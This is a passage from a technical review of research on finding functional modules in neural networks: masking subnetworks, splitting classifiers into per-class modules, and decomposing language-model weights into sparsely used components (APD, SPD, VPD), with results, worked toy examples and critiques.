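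In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a feedforward network on five formulas, including a + b, ab and a(a + b), with a penalty on the size of the weights. To find the subnetwork for a formula, they zeroed each weight separately, rather than learning a mask, and kept the weights with the largest effect on that formula. They then fed *a* and *b* to the subnetwork for a + b, and passed its output, together with *a*, to the subnetwork for ab. With a strong enough penalty, this chain computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network, without retraining.

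The parts were therefore reusable, but the experimenters had to connect them. They rounded the adder's output to binary digits and entered it as a new input. Csordás and colleagues think ordinary networks struggle to learn this step of passing one part's output to another. The sharing between formulas also fits their account. All five formulas had the same inputs but separate outputs, and the early layers stayed shared while the later ones specialised.

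In large language models, the answer also depends on the size of the parts, as large parts look shared between tasks and small ones look more specialised. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the importance of parts in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the parts were attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's set, depending on the scoring method. Sets of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that mattered in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of those that mattered in a typical example. A claim that a model does or doesn't reuse its modules is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the size of the parts.

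### Does the mask find a subnetwork or create one?

Choosing which weights to keep is a powerful form of training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes earlier work in which masking random weights, without training them, gave 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reports masked random networks that match a fully trained one. The random networks could not recognise photographs before they were masked. A mask over a trained network might likewise assemble a subnetwork that the full network never used.

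For example, in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a transformer to translate English into Japanese, using sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" were attached only to direct objects. The transformer scored 0% on sentences in which such phrases were attached to the subject. They then used examples of these new sentences to learn a mask with the method from *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021). The resulting subnetwork scored 57% on other sentences of the same type. For phrases attached to indirect objects, accuracy rose from 47% to 91%.

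Kumon and Yanaka take this to mean that the trained model already contained a partial solution. That may be true, but the full model was not using it successfully, and they had trained the mask on the same kind of sentence they tested it on. When they erased grammatical information from the subnetworks, they found that the solution relied partly on something other than sentence structure.

Csordás and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the mask builds a new computation. They trained masks only on functions that the network had already learned, so the easiest way to succeed should be to keep the weights that already compute them. They also masked half of a network's layers and left the other half intact. If the mask had built a new computation, the two halves should no longer have worked together, but accuracy dropped only slightly in nearly every case. The exception was a large feedforward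 network on the two additions, which they suspect combined several alternative pathways. Together, these arguments make a wholly new computation unlikely, but they don't show how much the full network relies on the pathway that the mask keeps.

As a more direct control, Lepori and colleagues also masked untrained networks. They found subnetworks that could perform one subroutine and not the other in these random networks too, so a subnetwork's success proves little on its own. Removing the subnetworks was more informative. This reduced all performance to chance in random versions of ResNet50, and often hurt the wrong subroutine in random versions of BERT-Small. Three of the six results for the trained ResNet50 did not differ significantly from those for the random versions: both parts of inside-and-contact, and the number part of number-and-contact.

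Even this control slightly favours the trained networks. Lepori and colleagues chose the settings for each mask to maximise the separation after removal in the trained network, then used the same settings on the random one. It would have been fairer to search for the best settings for both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a fully random network as a weak baseline and suggests further comparisons, such as partly trained networks. Kumon and Yanaka repeated their search during training and found that the subnetwork's accuracy on new sentence types improved only gradually, so the mask alone did not account for that accuracy.

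The subnetwork a mask finds can also be one of several that perform the same function. Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks from different random starts on a small image network and found an average overlap of 93%. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) reports an overlap of only about 3.7% across three masks for the same knowledge in GPT-2 small, a language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative sets of neurons were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

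The two-addition networks also had such alternatives. When Csordás and colleagues removed one adder's hidden weights but left the input and output layers unmasked, accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums, including the one whose adder they had removed. Anyone who wants to edit or delete a function should therefore train several masks and test removing all the weights they select at once, because a single mask may miss the alternatives.

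## Splitting a classifier into one module per output class

A classifier's output classes provide a ready-made list of functions by which to divide it. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split a ten-class network into ten modules, each a reduced copy of the network that recognises one class against all the others. Their method requires no further training. It runs examples through the network, records which units are active and deletes weights based on that activity.

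Each class module takes an image and outputs a yes or no with a confidence level, so modules from different networks at least have compatible inputs and outputs. To rebuild the full classifier, Pan and Rajan run all ten modules on the same image. If exactly one module accepts the image, that module's class is the answer. If several or none accept it, the answer comes from the module with the highest confidence in its own class.

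### The three steps

The first step finds the units that are active for the class. A ReLU unit with an output of zero is inactive and contributes nothing on that example. Pan and Rajan run up to 1,000 examples of the class through the network, and whenever a hidden unit is inactive on one of them, they set its incoming weights and bias to zero. A unit therefore survives only if it is active on every example. This could delete nearly everything, so the removal stops when only 10% of the weights into the output layer are left. (The step also zeroes any negative weights into the hidden units that survive.)

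The result tends to accept every image, because it has lost the units that respond to other classes. The second step runs examples of those classes and restores the weights into hidden units that are active on those examples. The third step merges the outputs for the other classes into a single "any other" output, whose weights are the averages of the weights it replaces.

Suppose a network has classes A, B and C, four inputs, and four hidden ReLU units that each copy one input. Its output weights are:

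| Output | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A typical A has the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0), a typical B has (0, 1, 1, 0) and a typical C has (0, 0, 1, 0). To build the module for A, step one runs the network on the typical A and removes h₃ and h₄, which are inactive. Step two runs it on the typical B and C and restores h₃, which is active on both. Step three averages the output weights for B and C to form a single "any other" output, with a weight of −1 from h₂ and 2.5 from h₃.

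| Input | Original scores (A, B, C) | After step one | After step two | Finished module (A, any other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical A | 4, 1, −3 | 4, 1, −3 | 4, 1, −3 | 4, −1 |
| Typical B | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 1.5 |
| Typical C | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2.5 |

After step one, A has the highest score for all three inputs. Step two corrects this, but after the merge the module again accepts the typical B as an A, because averaging B's score of 3 with C's score of 0 gives only 1.5. The vote corrects this mistake because a module for B, built in the same way, scores 3 against 1 on this input. That makes it more confident than the module for A, so the final answer is B.

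This repair works in general. Let zₖ be the original score for class *k*, *n* the number of classes and S the sum of all the scores. If no hidden units have been removed, module *k* favours its own class by

$$z_k-\frac{S-z_k}{n-1}=\frac{n z_k-S}{n-1}$$

which is largest for whichever class had the highest original score. Ten uncut copies of a ten-class network, each with a merged output layer, would therefore give exactly the original answers. So if accuracy survives the split, that alone is no evidence that the modules are separate. It also matters how much of the network they share.

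The procedure can remove a unit that the network needs for unusual inputs. The fourth hidden unit, h₄, responds to an unusual kind of B with inputs (1, 0, 0, 1), which the original network classifies correctly by 4 to 3. Step one removes h₄ from B's module because ordinary Bs don't activate it. Step two restores it to the other modules only if the examples include an unusual B. Otherwise, A's module accepts the unusual B by 3 to 0, B's module rejects it, and the answer changes to A. Accuracy would barely change on a test set with few unusual Bs.

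### Results on small images

Pan and Rajan tested 16 fully connected networks, with one to four hidden layers of 49 units each, on four sets of small greyscale images: handwritten digits (MNIST), the handwritten letters A to J (EMNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST). In 9 of the 16, the recombined modules were at least as accurate as the original network. The average loss in accuracy was 0.01 percentage points, but one network trained on letters gained 3.45 points. Without it, the average loss is still small, at about 0.24 points.

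However, the modules overlapped considerably. Pan and Rajan measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides what two modules have in common by everything that appears in either. The index is 0 for modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. It averaged about 0.55 across the 16 networks. In the nine networks that lost no accuracy, about 34% of a module's weights were zero. Ten such modules running together would have more than six times as many nonzero weights as the original network.

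Another version of the procedure failed to combine low overlap with good accuracy in any of the 16 networks. It ran the examples of other classes first and the target class second, so the removals came last. In 14 networks, the overlap fell below 0.15, but accuracy fell to 23% or less. In the other two, accuracy stayed at 96% and 84%, but the overlap stayed at about 0.5.

Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, trained masks for class modules and deliberately made the modules share weights instead of keeping overlap low, so that a model assembled from several of them stays small. This makes sense for saving memory, but changing a shared weight to repair one module may disturb the others.

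To test reuse, Pan and Rajan paired modules from one network to make two-class classifiers. On average, these were about as accurate as networks trained from scratch on the same two classes. But on T-shirts and shirts, the paired modules scored 52.4%, while the network trained from scratch scored 84.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the two modules could barely tell these similar classes apart.

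Pairs from different datasets did worse, losing 5.4 points when a digit module joined a letter module and 8.3 when it joined a Japanese character module. Digit and letter pairs with the same rank in their datasets, such as 0 with A or 3 with D, averaged 74%, while all the other pairs averaged 96%. Visual similarity is unlikely to explain this gap, so some of the loss may come from how the experiment combined the modules rather than from the modules themselves. A combination of modules for all ten digits and the letters A and B scored 83.4%, compared with 91.5% for a network trained on all twelve classes.

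Replacing modules also gave mixed results. When Pan and Rajan replaced single modules in one-layer networks with modules from four-layer networks, accuracy rose in only 10 of 40 cases and fell by 0.76 points on average. Replacing a module known to be bad worked better. They trained a digit network on only 500 examples of the digit 5 and 6,000 of every other digit. Replacing its module for 5 with one from a better network raised overall accuracy from 96.8% to 98.7%.

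Replacing a class module is easier than replacing a part inside a network. Each class module takes in the image and produces an answer, so its internal parts do not have to connect with the other modules. Only the modules' confidence levels have to be comparable for the vote, and separate training runs do not guarantee that they will be.

### When one filter serves every position

Convolutional networks reuse each filter at every position in an image, so zeroing a filter's weights because one of its outputs is inactive would disable the filter at every position. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) instead leaves the filters unchanged and records, for each module, which output positions to set to zero.

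Suppose a filter with weights 1 and −1 slides along a row of four pixels. On the row (0, 0, 5, 0) it produces 0, −5 and 5. If every example of the class, like this one, makes only the third output positive, the module's record lists positions 1 and 2. An example of another class, (5, 0, 0, 0), produces 5, 0 and 0. If the second step uses this example, it removes position 1 from the list, and the finished module zeroes only position 2. Another module can keep a different list for the same filter. Pan's 2022 dissertation, *Decomposing deep learning models into modules*, describes this as "unsharing" the weights, although the weights stay the same and only the outputs that each module uses change.

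The record starts with every position that is inactive on the first example of the class. Each later example removes from the record any position where it produces a positive output. A position therefore stays in the module if at least one example uses it, whereas the 2020 procedure removed a unit if any example left it unused. The new rule is better at keeping positions that unusual members of a class use, provided that some of those members are among the examples. The second step uses roughly equal numbers of examples from inside and outside the class. With 200 classes, it uses 1,000 examples of the target class and five from each of the others.

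Pan and Rajan also worked backwards from the merged output layer to remove positions that served only the other classes. In a convolutional layer, they could remove an input position only if every output position it fed was already marked for removal. Going back to the image did not help, so they stopped at the last convolutional layer.

They tested nine networks, ResNets of three depths trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Splitting and recombining the networks lowered accuracy by 1.77 percentage points on average. The largest drop was in a CIFAR-10 network, from 85.3% to 78.6%. The Jaccard index between a module and the whole network averaged 0.63, so the modules were again large.

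| Use of the modules | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two classes from one dataset, against a network trained from scratch | +2.5 |
| Two classes from different datasets, against a network trained from scratch | −12.1 |
| The same, after showing each module the other's class | −7.6 |
| Replacing a module with one for the same class from another network, against the modules before the swap | +0.7 |
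| Replacing a CIFAR-10 module with a CIFAR-100 module, against a network trained from scratch | +2.5 |

A plausible cause of the loss across datasets is that the second step trains a module to reject only the classes in its own dataset. A module for a CIFAR-10 class, for example, is not trained to reject a new class from CIFAR-100. Repeating the step with examples of the new class recovered about a third of the loss.

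One motivating example was Google Photos, which had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan proposed replacing the faulty module instead, and tried this on a 202-class network to which they had added "person" and "gorilla". Using a gorilla module from a network trained for longer raised the modules' overall accuracy from 26.0% to 27.2%. But overall accuracy across 202 classes is a poor measure of whether the repair worked, and they do not report the relevant measure, which is how often the network labels people as gorillas.

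Reusing or replacing modules produced about 37 times less carbon dioxide than training from scratch. That figure excludes the one-time emissions from splitting the network, which ranged from 116 pounds for a CIFAR-10 network to 3,800 pounds for an ImageNet one. Pan and Rajan acknowledge that the ImageNet figure is high. An overall saving for that network depends on reusing its modules many times.

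The same problem of shared weights arises in recurrent networks, to which Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022) extended the algorithm.

### Training networks to split well

If ordinary training spreads each class across most of the network, one remedy is to change the training. In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) added two penalties to the usual error, one for using different filters on images of the same class and one for sharing filters between classes. Small additional layers, trained along with the network, select the filters used for each image. The resulting modules kept 14.6% of the filters on average, and accuracy fell by 1.13 percentage points. An earlier method that split networks after training had kept 56.8% of the filters.

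Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, dropped the additional layers, applied similar penalties directly to the units' activity, and added a third penalty that keeps overall activity low. Their method also works in fully connected layers, which Qi and colleagues' method copies whole into every module. Their smallest modules kept the original network's accuracy while averaging 2.1% of its size, with 1.4% overlap in weights. They also found that models assembled from Qi and colleagues' modules lost over 40% in accuracy unless they were trained further, which is a serious drawback for modules meant for reuse.

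These results show that class modules can be small and separate if training encourages it, but not that ordinary networks contain such modules. Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) object in *CORTEX* that penalising similar activity across classes can discourage useful sharing, such as using the same fur features to recognise both cats and dogs.

Single classes may also be the wrong size for a module. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) made groups of units compete for each image without using its class label. The groups came to specialise in broader categories such as dogs or vehicles, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

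### Agreement near the decision boundary

Test accuracy doesn't always reveal changes in behaviour, so Lee and colleagues proposed a stricter test and a method, SAVED, designed to pass it. The test focuses on inputs near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Since the distance to the boundary is hard to compute, they use the gap between the two highest class scores instead. In the toy network, the unusual B has scores of 4 and 3, so its gap is 1, while the typical A has a gap of 3.

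A split must meet three conditions:

- **Agreement:** on the 20% of inputs with the smallest gaps, the recombined modules may give a different answer from the original network at most 10% of the time.
- **Separation:** no two modules may have an overlap above 0.5, using the Jaccard index.
- **Reduction:** every module must leave out at least 30% of the original network.

SAVED starts with one copy of the network per class. Each copy compares its own class's score with the highest score among the other classes, which avoids the dilution caused by averaging. The method generates additional inputs near the boundary by altering an input until the predicted class changes, then repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs on opposite sides. Finally, it trains a mask for each copy on both the ordinary and boundary inputs while keeping the network's weights frozen. The masks remove whole units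 or channels, and in the main experiments each module kept half of them.

Lee and colleagues applied this to the language model BERT-Small on two tasks: sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four topics (AG News). They also tried other ways of choosing what to remove, including Wanda, a pruning method that ranks weights by their size and their input activations.

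| Data and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, SAVED | 0.052 | 0.36 | Pass |
| AG News, SAVED | 0.21 | 0.40 | Fail |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on single weights | 0.0097 | 0.994 | Fail |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on whole units | 0.38 | 0.99 | Fail |
| DBPedia-14, SAVED with masks that start from weight size | 0.13 | 0.92 | Fail |

Wanda on single weights changed fewer than 1% of the difficult decisions, far fewer than SAVED did. But an overlap of 0.994 between two modules of equal size means that they share about 99.7% of their weights. Wanda had produced one smaller network that handles all 14 classes, and every "module" was a near-identical copy of it. Deleting the weights of one module would destroy the other 13. Wanda therefore compressed the network well but didn't separate it into distinct modules. The algebra for uncut copies explains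 why such a result can look so accurate, since identical copies can reproduce the original answers without each specialising in a class.

In the successful case, SAVED's most similar pair of modules had an overlap of 0.36, slightly more than two random halves of a large network would have. Random halves share a quarter of the network's units and together cover three quarters, which gives an overlap of 0.33. SAVED's two modules shared about 53% of their units, so they are not identical copies, but they are not independent either. A more direct test would be to remove one class's units from the full network and measure the effect on the other classes, but Lee and colleagues don't report this.

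Results also varied widely between classes. The best DBPedia module disagreed with the original on 1.7% of inputs near the boundary, and the worst on 50.7%. The recombined classifier still passed because the other modules could make up for the weak one. The individual figures matter more to anyone who wants to reuse a single module elsewhere, and the worst module would be close to useless on difficult inputs.

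Splitting failed for the two image networks that Lee and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 (a convolutional network) and DeiT-small (a transformer for images). Removing whole units or channels produced separate modules, but they changed too many decisions near the decision boundary. Removing single weights could preserve more of the decisions, but only when the modules were almost identical.

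Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely keep their decision boundaries when split, while vision models are hard to split. Their evidence about language models in general is thin, because they tested one small model on two datasets and it passed on only one. They note that the datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and number of classes, so it isn't clear why the model passed on one and failed on the other. The evidence on vision models comes from only two networks and one dataset. A failed search also doesn't prove that a network has no good split, and Lee and colleagues suggest that letting some classes keep more units than others might help.

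## Decomposing weight matrices into sparsely used components

A mask keeps or drops each weight whole, so it cannot separate two functions that share a weight. For example, a weight of 5 might be the sum of 3 used by one function and 2 used by another. Parameter decomposition can split such a weight. It writes the network's weights as a sum of simpler sets of weights, called parameter components, so that only a few of them are needed on any one input. The method works from the weights and a large sample of ordinary inputs. Researchers do not have to choose the functions in advance, and find out afterwards what each component does.

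*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered across several layers and overlap with the weights for other facts, but together they still form one set of numbers that someone could subtract from the network. Subtracting it should change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

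### Four requirements

There are endless ways to write a set of weights as a sum, and most of them reveal nothing about how the network works. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a sum that meets four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing the unneeded components, in any combination and wholly or in part, leaves the output unchanged.
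- Each component is as simple as possible. (Otherwise the whole network would qualify as a single component.)

The third requirement is strict because it counts components as needed even when their contributions cancel. Suppose that on some input three components contribute 5, 4 and −4 to an output score, for a total of 5. Removing the second and third together leaves the score at 5, so a test that only removes them together would classify both as unneeded. But removing only the second gives 1, and removing only the third gives 9, so both count as needed under the "any combination" rule.

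The weaker test would accept even a made-up decomposition. For example, a network with a single weight of 2 doubles its input. If the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the weight can be split into three components of 2, one for each input, and a fourth component of −4 that keeps the total at 2. Using only the current input's component always gives the right answer, even though the network has one mechanism for doubling rather than three. The stricter test rejects this decomposition because switching on a second component changes the answer for the input 1 from 2 to 4. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about a decomposition with one component for every item in the training set, which would amount to a giant lookup table.

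The strict rule also allows explanations of different inputs to be combined. If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another set accounts for the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without this property, explaining the output on one input would be of little help in understanding others.

### From gradient estimates to random removal

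The first method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from Braun and colleagues. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network. For every batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. Two further penalties push all the components to add up to the original weights and keep each one simple, meaning that its matrices read from and write to few directions.

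Braun and colleagues tried APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One of these had 50 hidden units but approximated 100 separate functions, x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Each unit therefore had to take part in several functions, so sorting the units into groups could not have separated the functions. APD found a component for every function. When they removed half of the components at random, the output barely changed if they spared the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they didn't.

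The results had flaws. Some components also partly computed a second function. In another test network, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 7 to 11% too small. APD was also sensitive to its settings.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Storing many components the size of the network takes too much memory, nobody knows in advance how many components to keep, and gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were gone. Their method, SPD, changes all three. To save memory, it splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

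$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A rank-one matrix has one read direction, v, and one write direction, u. Given the list of numbers *a* that enters the matrix, it computes v·a, which measures how far *a* points along v, and outputs that multiple of u. With v = (1, −1) and u = (2, 0), the input (3, 1) gives v·a = 2 and an output of (4, 0). The input (1, 1) gives 0, so on that input the component does nothing and the network can do without it. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which is how the method can find 100 functions in 50 units. (The researchers' own term for these pieces is "subcomponents", because one mechanism may combine several of them from different matrices.)

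In place of a fixed number of active components, SPD gives every component a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. It then tests these values by weakening the components at random:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top$$

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, so the mask m can fall anywhere from g to 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between, and one with an importance of 0.4 may lose up to 60% of its strength. SPD runs the network with W′ in place of W and trains the output to match the original network's output. A separate penalty pushes every importance towards 0. If an importance falls too low, the random masks weaken a component that the output depends on, the output changes, and training raises the importance again.

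SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks, without the shrinkage. It also recovered them in harder networks where APD performed poorly. All of these networks were still toy models.

A second network, trained at the same time, produces the importance values. In SPD this was a tiny network for each component, and it received only v·a, the strength of the component's input. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, explain why this fails for text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the network might have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second matters more for what follows. They let the importance network use information from other positions in the text, and tested it on a two-layer model that had to find an earlier marker and repeat the token (a word or piece of a word) after it. The decomposition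 recovered the expected two steps. Five of the six matrices it split used a single component each, and the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to repeat, used 11.

### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks test typical combinations of removals and can easily miss rare harmful ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random masks alone, they could find combinations of supposedly unneeded components whose removal made the output worse than random. They therefore developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for harmful combinations. At each training step, an optimiser adjusts the numbers r to make the output as wrong as it can, and VPD then trains the components with those masks. Bushnaq and colleagues think ordinary learned masks would very probably fail such a search.

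The complete training objective has five terms:

$$L=\beta_1 D_{\text{worst}}+\beta_2 D_{\text{random}}+\frac{\beta_3}{N}\sum_c G_c+\frac{\beta_4}{N}\sum_c G_c\log_2(1+G_c)+\beta_5\,\overline{\Delta^2}$$

The first two terms use the KL divergence to measure how far the masked network's predicted probabilities are from the original's, under the adversarial masks and under random ones. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. The third term keeps G_c low, where G_c is the sum of gᵖ for component *c* over the N token positions in the batch. The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so G_c becomes roughly a count of the positions that need the component.

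The fourth term is new in VPD and breaks up components that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose each job comes up at two positions in a batch, and the two jobs never share a position. A single component that does both has G = 4, and two separate components have G = 2 each, so the third term is the same either way. The fourth term is proportional to 4 log₂ 5 ≈ 9.3 for the combined component and 2 × 2 log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3 for the two separate ones, so it favors splitting.

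In the last term, Δ is what remains of the original weights after subtracting all the components, and the penalty keeps it small. VPD adds Δ back, so the parts always sum exactly to the original weights, but it treats Δ as unneeded on every input.

VPD's importance network is an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the activations of every layer at every position, including positions later in the text. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues used it to analyse. A considerable drawback is that identifying the few components a network needs at a time requires another, less transparent network. The importance values also differ between positions, so the same weight matrix acts as a different reduced matrix at each position, which matters wherever a network shares its weights.

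### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split the 24 weight matrices inside the layers, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the table that converts tokens to numbers and back. They provided 38,912 components, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, were active at each position.

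The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicted text. A lower loss means that the model gave a higher probability to the actual next token. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Components kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
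| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each component scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only components with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The active components give a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Improvements get harder as training goes on, and the original model had reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the active components reproduce a noticeably weaker model. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with earlier work on GPT-4, where replacing a single layer's activations with a sparse reconstruction gave a loss matching that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They note that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

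The third requirement did worse. Here an optimiser searched for the most harmful masks, and could weaken only what the importance network had marked as wholly or partly unneeded:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. By 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than this uniform model because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Some combinations of "unneeded" components clearly do matter, and VPD has made them harder to find but has not eliminated them.

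Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. When a network packs more mechanisms into a layer than it has units, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise. The noise normally averages out, but an adversary could remove every mechanism that pushes the output down and keep every one that pushes it up. It would be unhelpful to call all of these mechanisms needed for that reason. This argument is reasonable, but it probably doesn't explain all of the failure. The search had to use the same settings for all 128 text sequences in a batch, a restriction that Bushnaq and colleagues chose to stop it from exploiting noise in single inputs. They also suspect that much higher robustness is possible, but say they don't know how much is necessary. They suggest asking whether any removal that someone would realistically make is harmful. The loss of 2.84 under random masks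 suggests that most are not, although people who edit models don't choose components at random.

One case study by Bushnaq and colleagues shows that adversarial masks can reveal a dependence that simpler masks miss. After an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing a few attention components in the second layer at the last position cuts this to 0.015, so the model relies on them. Bushnaq and colleagues then repeated the removal within a reduced set of components selected for this prediction. With the remaining components scaled by their importance, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if the removed ones had no effect. Under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, in line with the original model. Selection with the simpler masks also kept only 14 components for this prediction, and these failed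 completely under adversarial masks. For a similar prediction one letter earlier, the adversarial search kept 162.

A component is much smaller than a functional module. Closing a bracket is a modest function, yet it takes well over a hundred components. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping components that tend to be needed together, but they rarely used it. It counts only components active at the same position, so it can miss a function whose parts work at different positions.

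Single components can still have recognisable roles, and they aren't confined to the architecture's own divisions, such as attention heads. In the second layer, one query component and one key component together make the model attend to the previous token in several heads at once. Removing the query component reduced this behaviour across heads. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism.

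Repeating the decomposition from a different random start gives different components. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component to its closest counterpart in another run, the average similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, on a scale where 1 means identical and untrained components score 0.13. They think, plausibly, that there may be a whole range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, the components from one run are only one way of dividing the network into parts.

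### Editing one component

Since a rank-one component has a single write direction, replacing that direction can change what the component does. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to try to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting the letter "o" after its first character, without changing its predictions after colons and equals signs elsewhere. They chose one of six components in the third layer that responded specifically to the first characters of emoticons, and pointed its write direction at the letter "o".

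The edit worked, and the researchers compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They measured unwanted changes in the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and in text in general.

| LoRA training set | Unwanted changes near emoticons | Unwanted changes in text generally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
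| 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

With enough data, ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA worked better than the hand edit. The hand edit needed no training examples, but LoRA also benefited from the decomposition, because the experimenters found its examples by looking for positions where the emoticon component was important. They describe the experiment as very preliminary and the example as "cherry picked", chosen because a few of the model's components seemed to handle only emoticons. The experiment shows that such an edit is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would be.

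### Decomposing only chosen behaviour

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and often only one behaviour is of interest. Christensen and Smith ran SPD on GPT-2 small, an older language model, using two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active components. Suppressing the directions specific to one athlete lowered the probability of the right sport. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had only affected recall of the sport from the athlete's name.

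Using so few inputs leaves a component's behavior on all other inputs unconstrained. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, therefore train on two streams of text. On the target text, a few rank-one components must reproduce the model's output. A catch-all component contains everything in the original weights that the rank-one components leave out. It stays fully on for general text, while an adversary weakens it on target text. Mechanisms needed only for general text therefore end up in the catch-all, and the method doesn't have to decompose them.

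They used the same four-layer model as Bushnaq and colleagues and targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This decomposition took about 7% of the compute of the full one and produced 1,638 components instead of 9,972. A model made of these components alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but broke down on every other language they tried, with divergences of 2 or more.

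The 1,638 components are therefore sufficient for CSS, but many are also active on other text, so removing them all would cause wider damage. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for components that rarely fire outside CSS. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such components harmed the model's performance on CSS and left its performance on other languages unchanged.

Their cleanest result comes from a narrower target in a 12-layer model, which had memorised the endings of two common Python lines, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 components. Removing some affected only the first completion and removing others affected only the second, which is a double dissociation. Removing the components specific to one completion erased it, with a divergence on other text below 0.01. When the researchers left general text out of training, the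 components reproduced both completions just as well, but removing them caused heavy damage elsewhere.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the write directions of matching components, and the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code. This is stronger evidence than removing components, because training did not optimise for components that could be rewired. They tried only two pairs, and both swaps worked. They acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case. If a network has several redundant mechanisms for one task, the method may find only some of them and leave the others in the catch-all.

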